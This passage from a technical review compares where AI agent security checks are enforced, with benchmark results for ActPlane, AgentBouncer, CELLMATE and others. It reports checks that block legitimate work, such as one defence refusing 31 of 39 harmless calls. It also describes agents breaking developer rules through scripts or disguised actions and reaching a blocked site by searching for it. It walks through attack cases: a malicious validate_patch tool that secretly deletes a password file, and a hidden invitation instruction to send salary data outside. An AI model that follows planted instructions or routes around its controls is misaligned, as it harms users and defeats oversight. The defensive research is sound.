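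## Whether the checks catch every effect, and what legitimate work they block

Even a correct rule fails if it is checked at a point where the effect isn't visible. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a coding agent with a tool called validate_patch, which confirms that a proposed code change is well formed but also silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. A rule on tool calls, a model judge or a human approver would have only a request to validate a patch to check, and the tool's reply would look normal.

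Stricter checks can also block legitimate work. One defence that Joos and Pradel tested avoided this attack only because it refused 31 of the agent's 39 harmless tool calls, which stopped the agent before it could reach the malicious tool or finish its task.

### What each enforcement point can see

An organisation can check an agent's actions at four main places.

| Where the check sits | An effect it can catch | An effect it can miss |
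|---|---|---|
| Tool call | An email addressed to a stranger | A deletion hidden inside a tool with a harmless name |
| Browser request | A new login key added to an account, whichever button the agent clicked | A change that a program makes to a local file |
| Operating system | A deletion by a script the agent started | A change a remote service makes to its own database |
| Receiving service | A forbidden change to one of its records, by any route | A hidden instruction that led the agent to make the request |

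Surapani and colleagues write that moving a check away from the model and closer to the resource gives it more power to stop an action but less context. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address.

A check on the tool call can detect the outside recipient, but it can't detect that the address came from an invitation unless another component supplies that history. It also misses any message that a sub-agent sends by contacting the mail service directly. The mail service handles every message, but this one arrives with a valid token, so without more information the service must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. A check in the software that coordinates the agent can trace where the address came from, but only the mail service can refuse a message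 that bypassed that software. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several enforcement points together.

Browser agents are also hard to restrict by checking their clicks, because a click's effect depends on the page. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) note that a click at the same screen position could open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking the agent's navigation tool also failed to keep it off a forbidden site, because it searched for the site and clicked the result. CELLMATE instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites. To interpret them, it needs a site map listing what each request does, which the researchers hope website developers will publish. It added 7.25–15% to running time in tests.

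Few websites publish such maps. According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), a system without one can limit which sites an agent contacts but generally cannot distinguish between operations on the same site. For example, it could not let an agent look up a booking on an airline's website while preventing it from cancelling one.

The operating system has the opposite problem, because it has detailed information about each operation but little about what the operation means. Programs make system calls to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Joos and Pradel note that installing a software package and leaking data can look identical at this level, since both appear as an encrypted connection to some address. Their system, AgentBouncer, sends network traffic through a proxy that can read the web address and contents of most requests.

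### A restriction lost between correct components

Restrictions can also be lost between two components that both work correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one specific summary to one specific recipient. The policy records both limits, but the credential the system issues for the mail service grants a general permission to send mail.

Suppose the agent then tries to send S to Bob because it misread a name or followed a hidden instruction. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine, has not expired and permits sending mail, so it delivers the message. Testing each component separately would find no fault, because the service never received the restriction it was supposed to enforce.

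The system can prevent this by having the mail service check the recipient and a fingerprint of the summary. A gateway can also check both before the request reaches the service. In that case, the gateway should hold the credential so that the agent cannot go around it.

Zhou and Zhang state the general requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of all effects those controls allow, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. The policy must allow every effect that the controls allow. In the mail example, the controls allow delivery to Bob but the policy does not, so the system fails this requirement even if the agent never writes to him.

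The condition tests only for actions that are wrongly allowed. A system that refused to send any mail would satisfy it, so false denials need a separate measure.

A computer can check the condition under three circumstances:

- **Restricted language.** The policy and the descriptions of tools' effects use a logic in which the comparison always finishes. Zhou and Zhang suggest Datalog or conditions over a finite set of values.
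- **Cautious descriptions.** When the exact effect is uncertain, the description includes everything that might happen. If the agent writes to a mailing list whose members are unknown, the check has to assume that Bob may be on it.
- **No way around the controls.** Every route to a protected effect passes through a check.

When a rule limits the order or number of actions, the comparison must cover their whole history. If the limit is one message, the agent may send S to Alice once but not twice.

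Ensuring that no route bypasses the controls is probably the hardest requirement to meet. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had restricted its agents' direct connections to the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a shared service could still make outside requests for the agents, so the restriction did not cover every effect they could cause.

### Effect contracts

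A tool's name and arguments may not reveal the effects that need to be checked against a policy, as with validate_patch. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which explicitly describe what a tool may read, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change elsewhere.

The system may block legitimate work if a tool's contract lists effects the tool cannot produce, and it may allow something the policy forbids if the contract omits an effect.

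A correct contract can also go out of date. Suppose a company approves a translation tool that processes documents on its own machines. After an update, the tool sends each document to an outside service. The agent still calls it with the same name and arguments, but the old contract doesn't list the disclosure. Any earlier proof that the tool stayed within the policy no longer applies, and the company has to decide whether its existing grants cover the new behaviour.

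Surapani and colleagues propose tying each approval to a tool's version and a fingerprint of its published description, and checking the policy again when either changes. But this would miss unannounced changes that a supplier makes on its own servers. Zhou and Zhang suggest also comparing the tool's code and observed network traffic between versions, and running the tool in an isolated environment. These methods would catch many changes, though a trial run can miss an effect that occurs only under unusual conditions.

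### ActPlane and the rules in 64 software projects

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters where a policy is enforced. The study began with 1,361 policies from the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. About 17% concerned matters such as writing style that leave no trace in system events, and another 38% required checking what a file contained. The remaining 607 concerned actions that an operating system could control, such as running a command or deleting a file.

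A typical rule is "run the full test suite before committing". ActPlane uses a language model to read the project, find the right test command and write a precise rule. The operating system then stops a commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit to the source code. The rule still applies if a script makes the commit. An agent can add restrictions while it works, but it cannot weaken those loaded before it started.

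For the main test, Zheng and colleagues sampled 38 of the 607 rules, two or three from each of 15 projects. A coding agent that could not see the enforcement systems produced five recorded runs, or traces, for each rule. Two complied, including one that closely resembled a violation. The other three broke the rule through an ordinary tool call, a script, or something that appeared to serve another purpose. This gave 76 compliant and 114 violating traces. An agent then continued from each trace for up to five more steps, and a language model judged the outcome.

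| System | Violations not corrected (of 114) | Compliant traces wrongly blocked (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that judges each tool call | 70 (61%) | 28 (37%) |
| Text patterns matched against each tool call | 76 (67%) | 28 (37%) |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 73 (64%) | 24 (32%) |
| ActPlane without explanations | 87 (76%) | 1 (1%) |
| ActPlane | 28 (25%) | 18 (24%) |

The middle column includes violations that a system detected but the agent did not correct. ActPlane failed to detect 23% of violations, compared with 25% for the version without explanations and 60–66% for the three systems that worked at the tool call. These three systems did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but detected almost none of the most hidden ones.

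The agent complied in 98% of detected cases when ActPlane's refusals included the rule it had broken and how to comply, compared with 31% for the version with generic refusals.

The test favours ActPlane because it included only rules that an operating system can enforce. But many of the compliant traces were deliberately close to violations, so ActPlane would probably block less than 24% of ordinary work. Overly broad rules caused 17 of its 18 false denials. Detection rose to 95% after the researchers gave the rule-writing model its failures and let it revise the rules once, but they measured this on the same traces.

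ActPlane also misses some unsafe behavior. In a separate test with 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, an unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of those. Some of the other 28 involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane does not evaluate. In others, it had a suitable rule, but the change happened inside a service whose operations it could not observe. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the unprotected agent had completed safely.

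### What the checks cost

Joos and Pradel compare security and lost legitimate work most directly, because they ran seven set-ups on the same coding tasks. They combined each of 85 harmful goals with four kinds of attack, including hidden instructions and malicious tools, to make 340 attacks. AgentBouncer handles routine system calls with saved decisions and fixed rules. A language model judges the rest before they run, based on the agent's task and its reason for using the tool.

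| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Harmless tool calls made to fail, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.4% | 71.5% | None |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on the first prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% | Does not check calls |
| Llama Guard on each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift, tool calls compared with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
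| AgentSentinel, system events judged afterwards | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer, system calls judged beforehand | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

Checking each tool call with Llama Guard stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but the agent completed only one of the 85 tasks. The attack rates alone don't show this difference. Small differences in completion rate mean little here, since a single task changes the rate by more than a percentage point.

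AgentBouncer blocked at least one operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but few of those calls failed, because many programs can continue without the blocked operation. For example, a command that lists files can show a user's number instead of their name if it is not allowed to look up the name.

It added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each task, and AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time. A 47-second delay hardly matters for a coding job that runs in the background. ActPlane's checks run without a model. With 32 rules, they added 1.9% to a replayed agent workload and 6.5% to a demanding software build.

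Published rates of unnecessary blocks or questions are much harder to compare across papers because they count different things.

| System | Published figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer | 0.25% | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the check |
| ActPlane | 24% | Compliant traces, many chosen to be difficult |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.4% | Real tool calls wrongly flagged |
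| Progent | 6% | Policy updates that needed approval |
| MiniScope | 18–60% | Simulated user requests that led to a question |

Even if checks cause only a small share of calls to fail, they can affect a large share of tasks. If an agent makes 40 calls per task and failures are independent, the chance that checks cause at least one call to fail is 1 − (1 − p)^40, where p is the rate of such failures per call. At 0.25% per call, about 10% of tasks would have at least one such failure. At 3.4%, about 75% would.

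User burden is the least well measured of these drawbacks. AgentSpec can ask the user about a suspicious call, but Joos and Pradel replaced this prompt with an automatic refusal to run the tests without people. The results therefore don't show how often AgentSpec would interrupt users, or how many of the blocked calls they would have allowed.

Checks do not always reduce how much work an agent completes. On 21 coding tasks chosen because they included rules ActPlane could enforce, the agent's score for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points with ActPlane. NOMOS blocked many of the airline agent's changes, but the agent's success rate did not fall.

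### Why a low attack rate is not enough

A benchmark records what an agent did under particular attacks, not everything its permissions allow. Suppose a team tests the mail agent 1,000 times and it emails only Alice. The measured violation rate is zero, but the agent's credential still lets it email anyone. A different model, a new hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake could lead the agent to email someone else.

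The choice of attacks also affects the result. Joos and Pradel adapted the collection of harmful actions that AgentSpec's rules were written for, so they warn that AgentSpec's 28.8% is optimistic. Someone who knew the rules could look for another way to cause the same harm. Normal test runs also leave out the timeouts, withdrawn approvals and simultaneous requests that cause some authorisation failures.

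Zhou and Zhang recommend giving each test task an explicit grant and checking the effects against it, without requiring the agent to follow one particular plan. Testers should also change conditions during the run, for example by withdrawing permission while a request is pending. Surapani and colleagues add the effort of writing policies and resistance to attackers who adapt to the defence. For the mail example, a useful set of measures would be:

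| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Violations carried out | Messages delivered to anyone except Alice, or with the wrong contents |
| Violations blocked | Attempts to send such messages that a check refused |
| Effects left open | Recipients the controls would allow, even if no test run used them |
| False denials | Refusals to send the approved summary to Alice |
| Completed tasks | Runs in which Alice received the summary |
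| Burden | Added delay, model costs, questions to the user and time spent writing rules |

Attack benchmarks usually don't count the forbidden effects an agent could still cause. Testers can count them by examining the credentials and rules directly, or by having a test program try forbidden actions without waiting for an agent to choose them. The count is only as complete as the testers' knowledge of what each tool does.

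### What this means for the five views

The evidence on indirect effects supports the case for limiting credentials. A service checks the credential whichever script or sub-agent sends the request, so it still blocks actions the credential doesn't permit, but it can't enforce limits it never receives.

ActPlane shows that fixed rules can apply to actions a tool-call check would miss. However, only 26% of the policies whose effects a system could observe named all the commands and files needed to enforce them. The others depended on the project or the current task, so ActPlane uses a model to supply the missing details. In AgentSpec, a rule that was too crude blocked any use of Python, one of the agent's main tools for running and testing code. This stopped many attacks but also a great deal of ordinary work.

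AgentBouncer is the most encouraging result for supporters of model judges, since its judge could see actual operations and still take the task into account. Drift also uses a model, but it missed most attacks because it saw only the tool calls. AgentBouncer's judge also couldn't see what a program would write to a startup file, only that it was trying to write there, and 5 of the 20 attacks of that kind succeeded.

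Human approval has the same weakness when the approver sees only the tool call. Even a careful person would probably approve validate_patch, because the deletion is not in the request. People may be more useful after an automatic refusal. Surapani and colleagues propose showing the user the blocked operation and what influenced it, with options to approve it once, narrow it or confirm the refusal. None of these tests measured how well people make that choice.

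The evidence for stopping and undoing harmful actions is mixed. AgentSentinel ends a program after it observes a harmful event, but in 24 of the 340 attacks the full damage had already happened by then, and in 37 more, part of it had. Every system tested missed some attacks, as supporters of this approach expect. But if an agent deleted a file while validating a patch, a log of tool calls would show only the validation, so nobody would know to restore the file.
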